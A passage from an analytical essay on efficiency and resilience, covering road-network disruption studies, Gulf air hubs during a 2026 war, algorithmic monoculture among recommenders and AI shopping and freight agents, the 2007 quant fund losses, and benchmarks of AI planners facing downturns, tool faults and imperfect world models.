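Ganin and colleagues treated intersections as junctions and road segments as links, and used census data to estimate how many people live near each intersection. In their model, the number of commuters between two places depends on the destination's population and the distance. All drivers take the route that would be fastest on empty roads, and speeds fall as more cars share a lane. The researchers set the model's parameters using observed delays from 20 of the cities and tested it on the other 20, where modelled and observed delays had a correlation of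 0.63. The model was far off for New York, where the modelled delay was 108 hours a year per peak-period car commuter and the observed delay was 72. It leaves out public transport, which saves each of those commuters an estimated 63 hours a year there.

Ganin and colleagues call a road network efficient if the annual delay per commuter is short, and resilient if a disruption adds little to that delay. To simulate a disruption, they picked 5% of road segments at random, favoring longer ones, and cut their speed to 1 km/h. Drivers in the simulation then took the fastest routes given the slowed segments. The researchers repeated this 20 times for each level of disruption.

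Delays rose by 9.5% in Los Angeles and by 56% in San Francisco, two cities with similar delays in normal conditions. Traffic in Los Angeles spread to smaller roads, while in San Francisco it piled up on the main highways because the city depends on a few roads with few substitutes. The Los Angeles network was thus inefficient but resilient. In Virginia Beach, Providence and Jacksonville, by contrast, delays were normally short but grew sharply under the disruption.

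Normal delay and added delay have a moderate correlation of 0.49 in Ganin and colleagues' figures, although they conclude that efficiency and resilience "are not correlated". A correlation this strong would be very unlikely to arise by chance among 40 unrelated pairs (p ≈ 0.001). The efficient cities, those with shorter normal delays, tended to lose fewer additional hours and so were somewhat more resilient on average, but normal delay accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in added delay.

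This goes against a simple trade-off between efficiency and resilience. Total delay under disruption is the normal delay plus the added delay, so a positive correlation between normal and added delay means that cities with short normal delays also tended to have short total delays during the disruption. In the quality-and-exposure model, this corresponds to a slightly negative reward for exposure, where choosing options by their calm performance gives mild protection against disruption.

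Percentage increases can give a different impression from hours lost. Suppose delays rise from 20 to 28 hours in one city and from 60 to 72 in another. The first city has the larger percentage increase, 40% against 20%, but it loses fewer hours, 8 against 12, and its delays are still much shorter. The percentage for Los Angeles is low partly because its delays were already long.

The ranking of cities by resilience changed little with the severity of the disruption, except for San Francisco, which was the most fragile of six representative cities when less than 20% of roads failed but did better than Boston and Washington in more severe disruptions. Ganin and colleagues rated Washington the least resilient of the 40 cities and point out that 2.5 cm of snow brought it to gridlock one evening in January 2016. A single evening is weak evidence, but the model's predictions for disrupted traffic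 have little other support because they validated it only against normal delays.

The study has other limits. It closed roads at random, and an attacker who chose San Francisco's few critical roads could do more damage with fewer closures. Drivers in the model also know about every blocked road before they set out, so the results measure the losses of people who can switch routes. Because these drivers choose routes without considering congestion, the model may send too many of them down the same detour. Ganin and colleagues warn that investments to reduce normal delays may make rare disruptions worse, but they compared different cities and did not follow any city through such an investment.

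### The Gulf air hubs in 2026

An airline's hub-and-spoke network is optimized for calm conditions. Linking 100 cities directly to each other takes 4,950 routes, but linking each of them to a hub takes only 100. Every connection then depends on the hub and the airspace around it.

In 2025, nearly one in six of the world's connecting passengers travelled through the Middle East, according to The Straits Times' *Experiencing turbulence* (2026). Connecting passengers made up nearly half of all traffic in Dubai and Abu Dhabi and almost three-quarters in Doha, and the region had made them central to its economic strategy. The three hubs were good substitutes for each other if one airport had a technical fault, but a regional war could disrupt all three at once.

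War broke out on 28 February 2026, and restrictions on the airspace over Iran and Iraq followed. By the end of June, MEED's *Gulf aviation's toughest test since the pandemic* (2026) had reported thousands of cancelled flights and soaring fuel costs. Between April and June, Middle Eastern airlines' traffic, measured in passenger-kilometres, was down 30% overall and almost 50% on routes to Europe.

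Much of the capacity had returned by August. Emirates had restored 92% of what it had planned before the war, and Etihad was offering 9% more than a year earlier. Qatar Airways had reported in June that 85% of its network was back. Dubai still had 15% fewer scheduled seats in August than a year before, but remained the world's largest international airport by that measure. These figures show how quickly the airlines restored capacity, but are weaker evidence of passenger demand.

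Many travellers switched. Turkish Airlines carried 5% more customers after the war began, and Istanbul's main airport handled more than eight million passengers in July, overtaking London Heathrow. Istanbul can connect Europe and Asia with only a slight detour, which was especially valuable because many Western airlines already couldn't fly over Russia. As in the five-junction network, the second closure disrupted routes that had provided a way around the first.

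Some airlines could switch too. Bahrain's Gulf Air kept flying during an airspace closure by using a hub at Dammam in Saudi Arabia. Its chief executive said transfer passengers made up for the lost point-to-point traffic (MEED, *Dammam hub kept Gulf Air flying during airspace closure*, 2026). Airports and the hotels and shops that depend on their passengers can't move.

The 30% drop therefore measures what the Gulf airlines lost, but it is a poor guide to the harm to passengers. Someone who booked through Istanbul in May counts fully towards the airlines' loss but may have paid only a little more or arrived an hour later. Someone who was waiting for a connection in Doha when the war began may have lost several days.

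Even a large loss should be compared with the years of traffic before it. A 30% drop over three months equals about 27 days of normal traffic. If traffic had been 30% lower throughout the first six months of the war, the loss would equal about 55 days, or 1.5% of ten years of normal traffic. The lost profits would be a larger share of ten years' profits, because aircraft and terminals cost money even when empty.

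A similar calculation for passengers depends on how much the hub saves on each trip. Suppose a Gulf connection is $80 cheaper than the next best one, and a disruption costs a passenger $1,500 in new tickets and hotels. The Gulf connection then costs less on average as long as disruptions affect fewer than about one trip in 19. A passenger who made one such trip a year for ten years without a disruption would have saved $800, a little over half the cost of one disruption. These amounts are invented, but they show why the losses of 2026 don't prove that passengers were wrong to use the Gulf hubs.

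It was still unclear in August whether the change would last. In early July, the airlines' trade association, IATA, had described the diversion of traffic as probably temporary. Paul Chiambaretto, an air transport specialist at Montpellier Business School, thought the crisis was becoming structural as travellers formed new habits. New aircraft also make it easier to avoid hubs. The Airbus A321XLR can fly for 11 hours with 200 passengers, which can make direct routes between smaller cities profitable, and Qantas plans to start 22-hour non-stop flights between Sydney and London at the end of 2027. These flights will still depend on open airspace along the way.

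## Do recommenders and AI agents send many people to the same option?

When war closed the airspace around the Gulf hubs, it disrupted everyone connecting there. Exposing many people to the same risk doesn't necessarily change the average loss, but it raises the variance of the total loss.

### The variance of a shared risk

Suppose each of n people loses an amount L with probability p. The variance of one person's loss is p(1 − p)L². If the n risks are independent, their variances add, so the variance of the total loss is np(1 − p)L². If everyone shares one risk, the total loss is n times one person's loss, so its variance is n²p(1 − p)L².

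In the earlier example of 1,000 drivers and a 5% chance of closure, the standard deviation of the number of late drivers is about 7 if each driver uses a separate bridge and about 218 if they all use the same one.

Many real risks are only partly shared. If n people face risks and every pair of those risks has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the total is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times as large as it would be for independent risks. For 1,000 people, a correlation of only 0.01 makes the variance about 11 times as large.

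People may also split among several options. If a share sⱼ of them uses option j, and the options fail independently, each with probability p, the variance is n²p(1 − p)L² times the sum of the squared shares. Economists call this sum the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) and use it to measure market concentration. It is 1 if everyone uses the same option and 0.1 if ten options have equal shares.

The HHI doesn't measure p or L, so a study that measures only how people divide among options can't show whether the popular ones are fragile. The HHI can also be misleadingly low if many options depend on the same condition.

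### When a more accurate shared ranking does harm

Sharing a ranking can do harm even without a shock. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) analyzes two firms that each hire one candidate from the same pool. Each firm can use its own evaluator or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

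In a small example, three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0. Each private evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The rankings follow the Mallows model, in which each pair in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by a constant, here 0.5 for the evaluators and 0.46 for the algorithm. The table gives the average value of a firm's hire.

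| This firm uses | Other firm uses its own evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own evaluator | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| The algorithm | 63.8 | 61.8 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it and get 61.8. They would have got 62.1 if both had used their own evaluators.

The firm that hires second bears the loss. If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm has to take the algorithm's second choice, because the first firm has already hired the top candidate. With its own evaluator, the second firm would often have a different first choice, and under Kleinberg and Raghavan's conditions that candidate is better on average than the algorithm's second choice. They also assume that the second firm does better when the first firm uses a less accurate ranking, because the first firm is then more likely to leave a good candidate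 behind. Under these conditions, they prove that for any accuracy of the private evaluators, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would adopt even though it leaves them jointly worse off.

The theorem doesn't establish how large the loss is or how often it occurs. In the example, the loss is about 0.5% and arises only if the algorithm ranks the best candidate first between roughly 59.3% and 60.6% of the time. Below that range, the firms would not both adopt the algorithm, and above it, they gain from sharing it.

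Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, found that if no firm can gain by changing its source of advice, the firms' hires are worth on average at least half as much as under the best possible allocation of sources. This holds for any number of firms and sources.

The proof starts with the candidates that firms would hire under the best allocation. If at least half of their value is in candidates hired by other firms before the intended firm's turn, those hires count towards the actual total, so the actual total is at least half the best one. Otherwise, more than half of the value is still available, and firms could obtain at least that much by switching to the source they would use under the best allocation. Since no firm gains by switching, their actual hires must already be worth at least that much in total.

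The limit on the loss holds only if every source is at least as likely to rank two candidates correctly as incorrectly. Kleinberg and colleagues show that without this condition the loss can be arbitrarily large. A regime change could break the condition by making a ranking learned from past data systematically wrong. Neither paper models such a change, so their results describe the loss from concentration in stable conditions, not the fragility of the favoured candidates.

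### Navigation services in Florence, Milan and Rome

Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*, simulated the morning peak in three Italian cities. They estimated demand from GPS records and took recommended routes from Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and three TomTom services. They then raised the share of drivers who follow a service from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

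At 0%, the baseline, drivers choose their own routes with imperfect knowledge. The simulation multiplies the travel time of each road segment by a random factor between 1 and 5 and gives each driver the route that then looks fastest. Route diversity is the number of road segments that at least one vehicle uses.

| City | Fall in route diversity at full adoption, heavy traffic | Share of CO₂ emissions on major roads at 0% adoption | At 100% adoption |
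|---|---|---|---|
| Florence | 11.8–14.3% | 17.6% | 36.3% |
| Milan | 3.8–6.9% | 9.9% | 26.4% |
| Rome | 9.7–14.3% | 26.0% | 33.7% |

The ranges cover the different services. Diversity first rose by at most about 1%, then fell below the baseline once somewhere between a quarter and a half of drivers followed a service. The shift of emissions towards major roads is more striking than the fall in diversity, because these roads make up only about 6% of the network. The diversity measure counts a segment with one car the same as a segment with a thousand, so it misses much of the concentration.

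The effect on emissions varied by city and traffic level. In light traffic, full adoption lowered emissions in Florence and Milan and had mixed effects in Rome. In heavy traffic, some services cut emissions in Milan by 19 to 22% at full adoption. In Rome, emissions were lowest at adoption rates between 20% and 70%, depending on the service. At higher adoption, Bing Maps raised them to 9.1% above the baseline. Cornacchia and colleagues suggest that the services moved Milan's traffic onto lightly used major roads, whereas Rome's major roads were already busy. Concentrating traffic can therefore reduce emissions as long as the favoured roads have spare capacity.

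Competition between services is unlikely to prevent concentration, because their routes for the same trip overlapped by 76% on average. Simulations in which drivers used different services gave similar results.

The baseline is the weakest part of the comparison. At 0% adoption, drivers spread out partly because the simulation adds random errors to their route choices. The results stayed consistent when Cornacchia and colleagues changed the size of the errors, but they didn't compare the baseline routes with those of real drivers who use no app.

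The study measured concentration, not fragility. It excluded accidents and roadworks by requesting routes for future dates, for which the services rely on typical traffic, and its simulation included no road closures. The effect of a closure would depend on the available alternatives. *A computational framework for quantifying route diversification in road networks* measured these in 56 cities by counting near-fastest routes and assessing how little they overlap. Rome scored 6.4 on a scale from 0 to 10, below the average of 7.45. Scores were low in city centres. Farther out, they tended to be lower near highways and ring roads, which navigation services also favour. This suggests that a closure there could be disruptive, but an app that reports the closure before people set out would reduce the disruption.

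Apps can also overload a road when no road has closed. *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (Toso, Frasca and Kibangou, 2023) models two roads with limited capacity. Suppose 3,000 cars an hour want to cross a city, and each road can take 2,000. One road takes 20 minutes even when full, and the other takes 30. Drivers who follow the app all choose the first road, and the rest split evenly. Once more than a third of drivers follow the app, more cars head for the first road than it can take. If everyone follows it, 1,000 cars an hour join a queue at the entrance while the second road stays empty. This happens because the app in the model leaves the queue out of its travel times. An app that included the queue would start sending drivers to the second road once the wait reached 10 minutes.

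### What AI shopping agents buy

AI agents that shop for people could concentrate demand in a similar way. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a mock online shop covering eight product categories, such as fitness watches and staplers. In each trial, the researchers showed an agent eight real products from one category on a single page and asked it to choose a good one for a typical person. They shuffled the products' positions between trials and estimated each product's market share from how often the agent chose it.

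The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced. Claude chose the Fitbit Inspire in 45% of the fitness-watch trials, and each of the others chose it in about 25%. If people used the three models equally, the Fitbit's share of sales would be about 32%, compared with 12.5% if all eight watches sold equally well. In some categories, the agents never chose certain brands, such as the Amazon Basics and Arrow staplers.

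A product's position on the page, which has little to do with the product itself, influenced the agents' choices. In a second experiment, Allouah and colleagues also varied prices, ratings and labels at random, which let them estimate the effect of each feature. If Claude would choose a product 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner, it would choose the same product about five times as often in the middle of the top row. All three models favoured the top row but differed in which columns they favoured. When thousands of people use the same model, its preference for certain positions affects all their purchases, not just one buyer's.

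During the study, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, and Allouah and colleagues repeated the trials with the same products. The best-seller changed in several categories. In toilet paper, for instance, Angel Soft replaced Cottonelle. The shares of the Fitbit Versa and a Kenmore washing machine each fell by 25 percentage points. The preview version had slightly favoured products in the bottom row, while the official release favoured those in the top row.

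For sellers, such an update is a regime change. A seller whose high sales depend on one model's preferences may lose those sales when the next version arrives, and all buyers who use the model may switch on the same day. The experiment shows that the shares of popular products can collapse, but not that popular products are more fragile in general. A product with a 5% share can't lose 25 points, so the largest falls had to be among products that were selling well. The experiment also didn't measure fragility for buyers, such as whether the favoured products broke or ran out more often.

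Allouah and colleagues' experiment also didn't include human shoppers, so it can't show whether agents concentrate demand more than people do. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) reviews early evidence that agents' choices are more uniform than people's. It also points out that agents can differ if they use different models or know more about the people they shop for. Allouah and colleagues removed the second source of variety by instructing every agent to shop for the same typical customer.

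### Fifty AI shippers and twenty carriers

The mock shop never ran out of stock and never raised its prices in response to demand. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulated a freight market in which both capacity and prices matter. Each day for 30 days, 50 AI agents each had one load to send and ranked three of 20 trucking companies. A load went to the first company on the agent's list with room for it that day. If all three were full, the load was not sent. Total capacity was 1.3 times expected demand.

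On the first day, the most popular carrier received up to 38 of the 50 first-choice requests, or 76%. The favourite depended on the set of carriers, not the model. With one fixed set, agents using GPT, Claude and Gemini models all chose the same carrier most often, the cheapest of the established companies with high reliability.

Giving the agents models from different vendors made little difference. At the end of the month, the three most popular carriers received 41% of recent first choices in mixed markets and 46% in markets with only GPT agents. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.075), but with only five mixed runs, Ezaki and colleagues can't rule out a modest benefit. In single-vendor markets, the share was 43% for GPT (in a smaller set of runs), 51% for Gemini and between 25% and 31% for Claude. The mixed result is close to the average of these three, as one would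 expect if the vendors' models had largely the same favourites.

The number of carriers an agent could see mattered more. With GPT agents, the top three carriers' share stayed between 26% and 31% when each agent saw up to ten randomly drawn carriers, and rose to 40% when it saw 15. The main reason is that shorter lists leave out the favourite more often. If each list shows 10 of the 20 carriers, half of the agents can't choose it.

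Showing each carrier's remaining capacity had the largest effect of any change to the platform's display. It cut the top three carriers' share from 46% to 29%. Shipper surplus, the value of a delivery minus its price, rose from 0.19 to 0.41 when averaged over all loads. Almost every load was shipped. The platform updated the capacity figures during the day, so later agents could see which carriers earlier agents had filled.

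The HHI of first-day requests was 0.31 without disclosure and 0.11 with it. If carriers failed independently and with equal probability, the standard deviation of the number of affected requests would be about 40% lower with disclosure.

However, no carrier failed in the simulation, and a carrier's quality affected its ratings but never whether a load arrived. The results therefore measure concentration but not the fragility of the most popular carrier. The agents' instructions differed only in a stated priority, such as cost or reliability, so Ezaki and colleagues regard the first-day concentration as an upper bound.

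### How capacity and prices spread demand

The initial crowding decreased even without disclosure. In the five main runs with GPT agents, the top three carriers' share fell from 79% on the first day to about 42%, and most of the drop came within a week. If the agents had chosen at random, the share would have been 18%.

Capacity limits were the main reason loads spread across carriers. Full carriers turned loads away, and those loads went to the agents' second and third choices. Cheap carriers without customer reviews got work this way and earned ratings. One had a true reliability of 0.90 but a rating of only 0.25 from four early reviews. It carried 81 loads during the month and finished with a rating of 0.84.

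Each carrier's price also changed daily by 10% of the gap between demand and capacity, measured as a share of capacity, so a carrier with requests for three times its capacity raised its price by 20%. In one run, the first-day favourite reached the maximum price within 13 days, and its share of first choices fell from 74% to about 12%. When Ezaki and colleagues made prices respond more slowly, the favourite lost share more slowly but ended up at about the same level. They interpreted this to mean that capacity limits spread the demand and prices determined how fast it spread.

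This correction raised the average price from 0.53 to 0.96 and halved the shippers' surplus. Disclosure avoided much of this cost because it stopped the crowd from forming.

Both mechanisms work only for options that fill up or become more expensive. Trucks and roads do, but a million people can use the same software without slowing each other down, so neither mechanism pushes them towards alternatives. The mechanisms also respond to crowding rather than to shared exposure, so they can spread loads over carriers that all depend on the same bridge.

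### The quantitative funds in August 2007

Crowding can also make a shock larger, as in the well-known losses of quantitative hedge funds in August 2007. These funds used statistical models to choose hundreds of shares to buy and hundreds to sell short (selling borrowed shares, hoping to buy them back for less). They held equal amounts of both, so a rise or fall of the whole market was supposed to have little effect on them.

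Khandani and Lo (2007) report in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* that the funds lost heavily on Tuesday 7 August and Wednesday 8 August, although the stock market as a whole moved little. Most continued to lose on Thursday. On Friday, the share price movements that had caused the losses largely reversed. By the following week, the press had reported that some of the most consistently profitable funds of this kind had lost between 5% and 30% for the month.

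Khandani and Lo argue that at least one large fund had to sell its portfolio quickly, possibly to cover losses on mortgage-related investments. Its sales lowered the prices of shares that similar funds also owned, and buying back the shares it had sold short raised the prices of shares they had also shorted. The other funds then reduced their positions to limit their risk, which moved prices further against all of them, and the funds whose portfolios overlapped most with the first fund's lost the most.

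A fall in share prices grows larger when more funds hold the same shares, as a simplified example shows. Suppose each fund has 100 million of its own money and borrows enough to hold 800 million in shares. If the shares fall by 1%, each fund loses 8 million and has to sell 56 million in shares to restore the ratio of eight to one. Suppose each fund's sale lowers the price by another 0.1%. If m funds hold the same shares, each fall causes a further fall 0.1m times as large, and an initial drop of 1% grows to about 1%/(1 − 0.1m).

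| Funds holding the same shares | Total fall in price | Loss of each fund's own money |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 9% |
| 5 | 2% | 16% |
| 8 | 5% | 40% |

With ten funds, each round of selling would push prices down as much as the round before, until other buyers stepped in. These invented numbers illustrate how strongly a fund's risk can depend on how many others hold the same position, as in carry trades.

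According to Khandani and Lo, the strategy's popularity also encouraged borrowing, because competition had reduced its profits over the years and funds borrowed more to keep their returns up. An investor who looked only at returns would not have seen this change.

In a follow-up paper using trading data, Khandani and Lo (2008) found signs that funds had begun to sell in July. Market makers, the traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell, also appeared to reduce their activity from 8 August. This left the market less able to absorb trades when the funds needed it to. Funds that had already cut their positions missed part of Friday's recovery.

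Each fund was diversified by the usual standards, since it held hundreds of positions, and no single share accounted for the losses. But the funds were concentrated in the same strategy. *Zooming In on Equity Factor Crowding* (2020) notes that the episode largely spared the market index, and therefore investors who only buy shares. The losses fell mainly on investors who had made the same choices.

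Unlike the navigation, shopping and freight studies, this case includes real losses from a shock to a favoured option. It supports the claim that sharing an option can make it more fragile. But Khandani and Lo did not test whether funds with better past returns lost more. They had no access to the funds' positions, so they inferred the events from simulated strategies and market data. They ask readers to treat their explanation with scepticism.

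## Do AI planners prepare for conditions they have not seen?

A planner can limit the damage of a shock by keeping reserves beforehand or by changing plans quickly afterwards. Researchers have begun to test whether AI agents do either, often in simulated companies. The strongest models tested in 2026 make some preparations, but they also often go bankrupt.

### Running a company in a changing market

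*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) had six AI agents run the farmers, roasters and retailers of a coffee supply chain for 90 simulated days. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most, closely followed by GPT-6 Astra. But three months of earnings can't show whether an agent would cope with a lasting change.

*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) tested slightly older models in a changing market. Each agent ran a fictional software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million. The economy expanded and contracted, customers' preferences drifted, and customers expected more as competitors improved. The agents had to infer most of this from sales records and social media posts. Of the 16 models, the table shows the three that made money in their best run and the three that never went bankrupt.

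| Model | Bankrupt runs out of 3 | Cash at the end of the best run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | $12.6 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | $11.3 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | $2.4 million |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 | $0.37 million |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | $0.08 million |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | $0.04 million |

GPT-5.6 Sol ranks second by best run, but it went bankrupt around day 190 in both of its other runs. Even with those two runs counted as zero, it averages $3.8 million a run, about ten times Qwen's best result. An owner who cares only about the average would prefer it, but one with a single company might not accept the risk of bankruptcy.

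Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote plans for different scenarios, and they forecast their cash four weeks ahead more accurately than three weaker models did. Fable 5 kept revising its strategy until late in its best run, while Opus 4.8 became more passive after it built up cash. This is some evidence of preparation, but three runs per model are too few to show whether the plans prevented bankruptcies.

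A simple set of rules ended with $15.8 million, more than any agent. It kept prices constant and concentrated on a few customer groups. But Chen and colleagues tried many variants in the simulator and kept the best, so the result partly reflects hindsight. They also found that removing the competitor made the task much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without a competitor, conditions changed less and customers expected less, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

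### A downturn at a simulated lender

*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in EnterpriseArena, a simulation in which a favourable period comes before a downturn. An agent manages the finances of a consumer lender with $15 million in cash and 5,000 borrowers. Each month for 132 months, it can close the books to get accurate accounts, try to raise money, or do nothing. Money from a successful request takes one to six months to arrive, so an agent that waits until cash is nearly gone may be too late. If cash falls below zero, the run ends with a score of zero.

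Han and colleagues tested eleven language models and report that 16% of runs survived. Five models never survived, while Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, had the highest survival rate at 80%. The unweighted mean of the survival rates in their table is 19%, but the reported 16% matches 8 survivors in 50 runs if Gemini 3.1 Pro is left out. The study describes five runs per model, which cannot produce Gemini's 50% survival rate. Gemini's published averages fit two runs.

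Most failures came between months 40 and 60, when economic conditions worsened. Two human finance experts survived the whole period. They raised money early, built up more than $150 million in cash, and closed the books in 94% of months. Qwen3.5-9B's cash peaked at about $100 million on average, compared with $39 million to $45 million for the five models that never survived.

A cash reserve is slack that helps even if nobody foresees the downturn. In EnterpriseArena, building one also sacrifices almost none of the final score, which is five times the last year's revenue plus remaining cash, minus a small charge for using tools. Money from new shareholders adds directly to the score and never has to be repaid, so even an agent that expected no downturn should raise money this way. The experts' reserve therefore doesn't prove that they anticipated the downturn, and the simulation doesn't test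 whether agents would accept a lower score in calm conditions in exchange for protection.

Some failures came from inattention. GPT-5.4 did nothing in 99% of months. At the start, it correctly noted that new loans were using up cash. It then ran a forecast with default assumptions, which showed cash doubling within a year, and decided it didn't need to raise money. Cash did rise, to $40 million in month 24. Three months later, cash had fallen by $6 million, but GPT-5.4 ran no checks and cited the previous month's balance.

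GPT-5.4's runs lasted 43 months on average, and those of Llama 3.3 70B, which raised no money, lasted 38. The cluster of failures may therefore partly reflect how long a neglected company's cash lasts. Separating this from the effect of the downturn would require running the same agents through other economic histories. All the runs used the same one, based on data from 2015 to 2025, in which months 40 to 60 correspond roughly to mid-2018 to the end of 2019. The survival rates are also imprecise because there were few runs, and newer models have since replaced most of those tested.

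### Replanning after something breaks

An agent without reserves can still limit its losses if it notices a change and responds well. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 400 tasks that require a series of software tools, such as a stock-price lookup followed by a currency converter. The researchers then made one or more tools fail. A visible fault produces an error message, while a silent fault produces a correctly formatted answer with wrong content, such as a negative number of items in stock. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the tasks, with and without a warning in its instructions that tools might fail.

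| Fault | Without warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 76% |
| Visible, temporary | 49% | 76% |
| Visible, permanent | 27% | 40% |
| Silent, temporary | 6% | 28% |
| Silent, permanent | 6% | 25% |

The warning fully compensated for temporary visible faults but only partly for the others. GPT-5.5 showed a similar pattern, completing 70% of tasks when there were no faults, 31% on average when there were faults, and 44% when there were faults and a warning. A permanent silent fault resembles a regime change that doesn't show up in a planner's data, because information keeps arriving in the usual form but is no longer reliable.

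Larger models were not much better at recovering from faults. Among the six models with published weights, each tenfold increase in size went with a gain of about 18 percentage points in completing tasks without faults, but only 5 points in recovery.

When an agent does notice a problem, it has to decide how much of the old plan to keep. *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (2026) compares methods for changing a travel itinerary after disruptions. Replanning the whole trip had the highest success rate when several disruptions occurred together. After a single disruption, repairing only the affected parts did about as well and preserved more of the original plan, which is useful for travellers who have already paid for their bookings.

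*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) tested five models in a grid game whose conditions shift every 25 steps. The best success rate was 50% on the smallest grid and 38% on the largest. The models also had noisy observations and unreliable moves, so the shifts account for only part of the difficulty. On the smallest grid, the four stronger models averaged 23 to 43 steps per win, so a typical win included at most one shift.

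Handling randomness is a separate problem from preparing for unseen conditions. *PlanU* (Deng, Deng and colleagues, 2025) found that several planning methods based on language models did much worse at stacking blocks when each action had a 20% chance of failing. That failure rate never changes, so a planner can learn it from experience.

### Searching inside a learned model

GPT-5.4 abandoned a justified concern because a forecast looked good. A similar problem affects planners that search for the best plan inside a world model, a program trained to predict what happens after each action. Suppose a delivery van makes ten turns and has four options at each. There are about a million possible plans, and a record of 10,000 trips covers at most 1% of them. The model has to extrapolate for the rest, and some of its predictions will be far too favourable. Because the planner picks the plan with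 the highest predicted value, it tends to pick one that the model has overrated, which is an example of the optimizer's curse.

*SAFER* (2026), a paper on planning for self-driving cars, shows how few errors it takes. In the notation of the earlier proof of expected disappointment (V for estimated value, μ for true value, w for the winner and b for the best option), the planner's regret has the limit

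μ_b − μ_w ≤ (μ_b − V_b) + (V_w − μ_w).

The right side contains only the model's errors for two plans, so a model that is accurate for nearly all plans can still lead to a bad choice. *SAFER* reduces these errors by adding staged failures to the training data and collecting more data from the situations that the planner's choices lead to.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that if a planner can vary its behaviour continuously, its model reverses the true order of at least one pair of behaviours, unless it ranks all behaviours correctly or gives them all the same value. A simplified model that misses only some of the differences between plans will therefore also rank at least one worse plan above a better one.

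The reversals can be small, and the paper also derives how far ahead a planner can look without risking large ones. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1, and the model's probabilities for the next step are never wrong by more than δ. Up to a horizon of

H = ½[1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

steps, there is no pair of behaviours for which the model prefers one by more than ε and reality prefers the other by more than ε. With ε = 1, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. An error of 1% then allows 11 steps, and an error of 0.01% allows 101.

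The limit δ must hold in the conditions where people use the plan. If the model assigns a probability of 1 to crossing a bridge that has closed, δ is 1 and the formula allows only two steps.

More powerful search doesn't always make a planner exploit its model more. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compares planners that improve a plan step by step with planners that sample many plans at random. For 10-step plans, all of them overestimated their returns by about 2 points, which the paper attributes to a training method that favours high value estimates. Its method that combines both kinds of search showed no sign of exploiting the model more than sampling did. *CriticJEPA* (2026) obtained better control from the same world models by changing how the planner generates and judges plans.

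### Subtracting the uncertainty

In offline reinforcement learning, a planner learns from a fixed record and can't try out its plans to correct the model. A common remedy for overestimates is pessimism. If r is the reward that the model predicts for an action and u is the estimated uncertainty of that prediction, the planner maximizes

r − λu,

where a larger λ makes it more cautious. Developers often estimate u by training several models on the same record and measuring how much their predictions differ. A method called MOReL, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes, instead treats highly uncertain steps as dead ends.

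Lower travel times are better, so the planner adds the penalty to them instead of subtracting it. Suppose a navigation app also considers an untried shortcut and has fewer records for the valley road than for the bridge.

| Route | Predicted minutes | Uncertainty | Minutes with penalty (λ = 2) | Actual minutes, bridge open | Actual minutes, bridge closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untried shortcut | 22 | 8 | 38 | 45 | 45 |
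| Bridge | 30 | 0.12 | 30.2 | 30 | 120 |
| Valley road | 36 | 0.5 | 37 | 36 | 45 |

Without the penalty, the app recommends the shortcut, which takes twice as long as predicted. With the penalty, it recommends the bridge, which is the right choice as long as the bridge is open.

Like shrinkage, the penalty doesn't account for a bridge closure, because all the models learned from trips on which the bridge was open and predict similar travel times for it. Raising λ doesn't help, because it adds more to the valley road's estimated time than to the bridge's. The most popular route has the longest record and therefore the smallest penalty, so pessimism can even concentrate more drivers on it.

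Pessimism can help if a regime change produces situations unlike those in the model's training data. Models trained only on summer driving may give different predictions of how a car moves on snow, and the planner will then avoid actions whose results are uncertain. But if the app has no information about whether the bridge is open, its inputs look the same on the morning of a closure as on any other day.

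### World models in unfamiliar scenes

In *stable-worldmodel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) tested how well planners work in unfamiliar scenes. In their task, a simulated pusher has to move a T-shaped block into a target position. They trained several world models on expert demonstrations, then took starting positions and goals from either expert data or recordings of random movements. In a further test, they also changed the background colour.

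| World model | Expert data | Random movements | Random movements and new background colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 94% | 50.8% | 6% |
| PLDM | 78% | 50.8% | 6% |
| DINO-WM | 92% | 20.0% | 10% |

DINO-WM's success rate was 14 percentage points higher than PLDM's on expert data but about 31 points lower on random movements. A developer choosing between these two by their expert-data scores would therefore have picked the worse one for random movements. However, LeWM scored highest on expert data and tied for highest on random movements, so a developer who picked the top model of the three would have done well in both conditions. All three nearly always failed with a new background colour.

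LeWM still did well when the background was white, as in training, or green, like the target. Maes and colleagues suggest that it relies on particular colour contrasts instead of the layout of the task, which would leave it exposed when those contrasts change.

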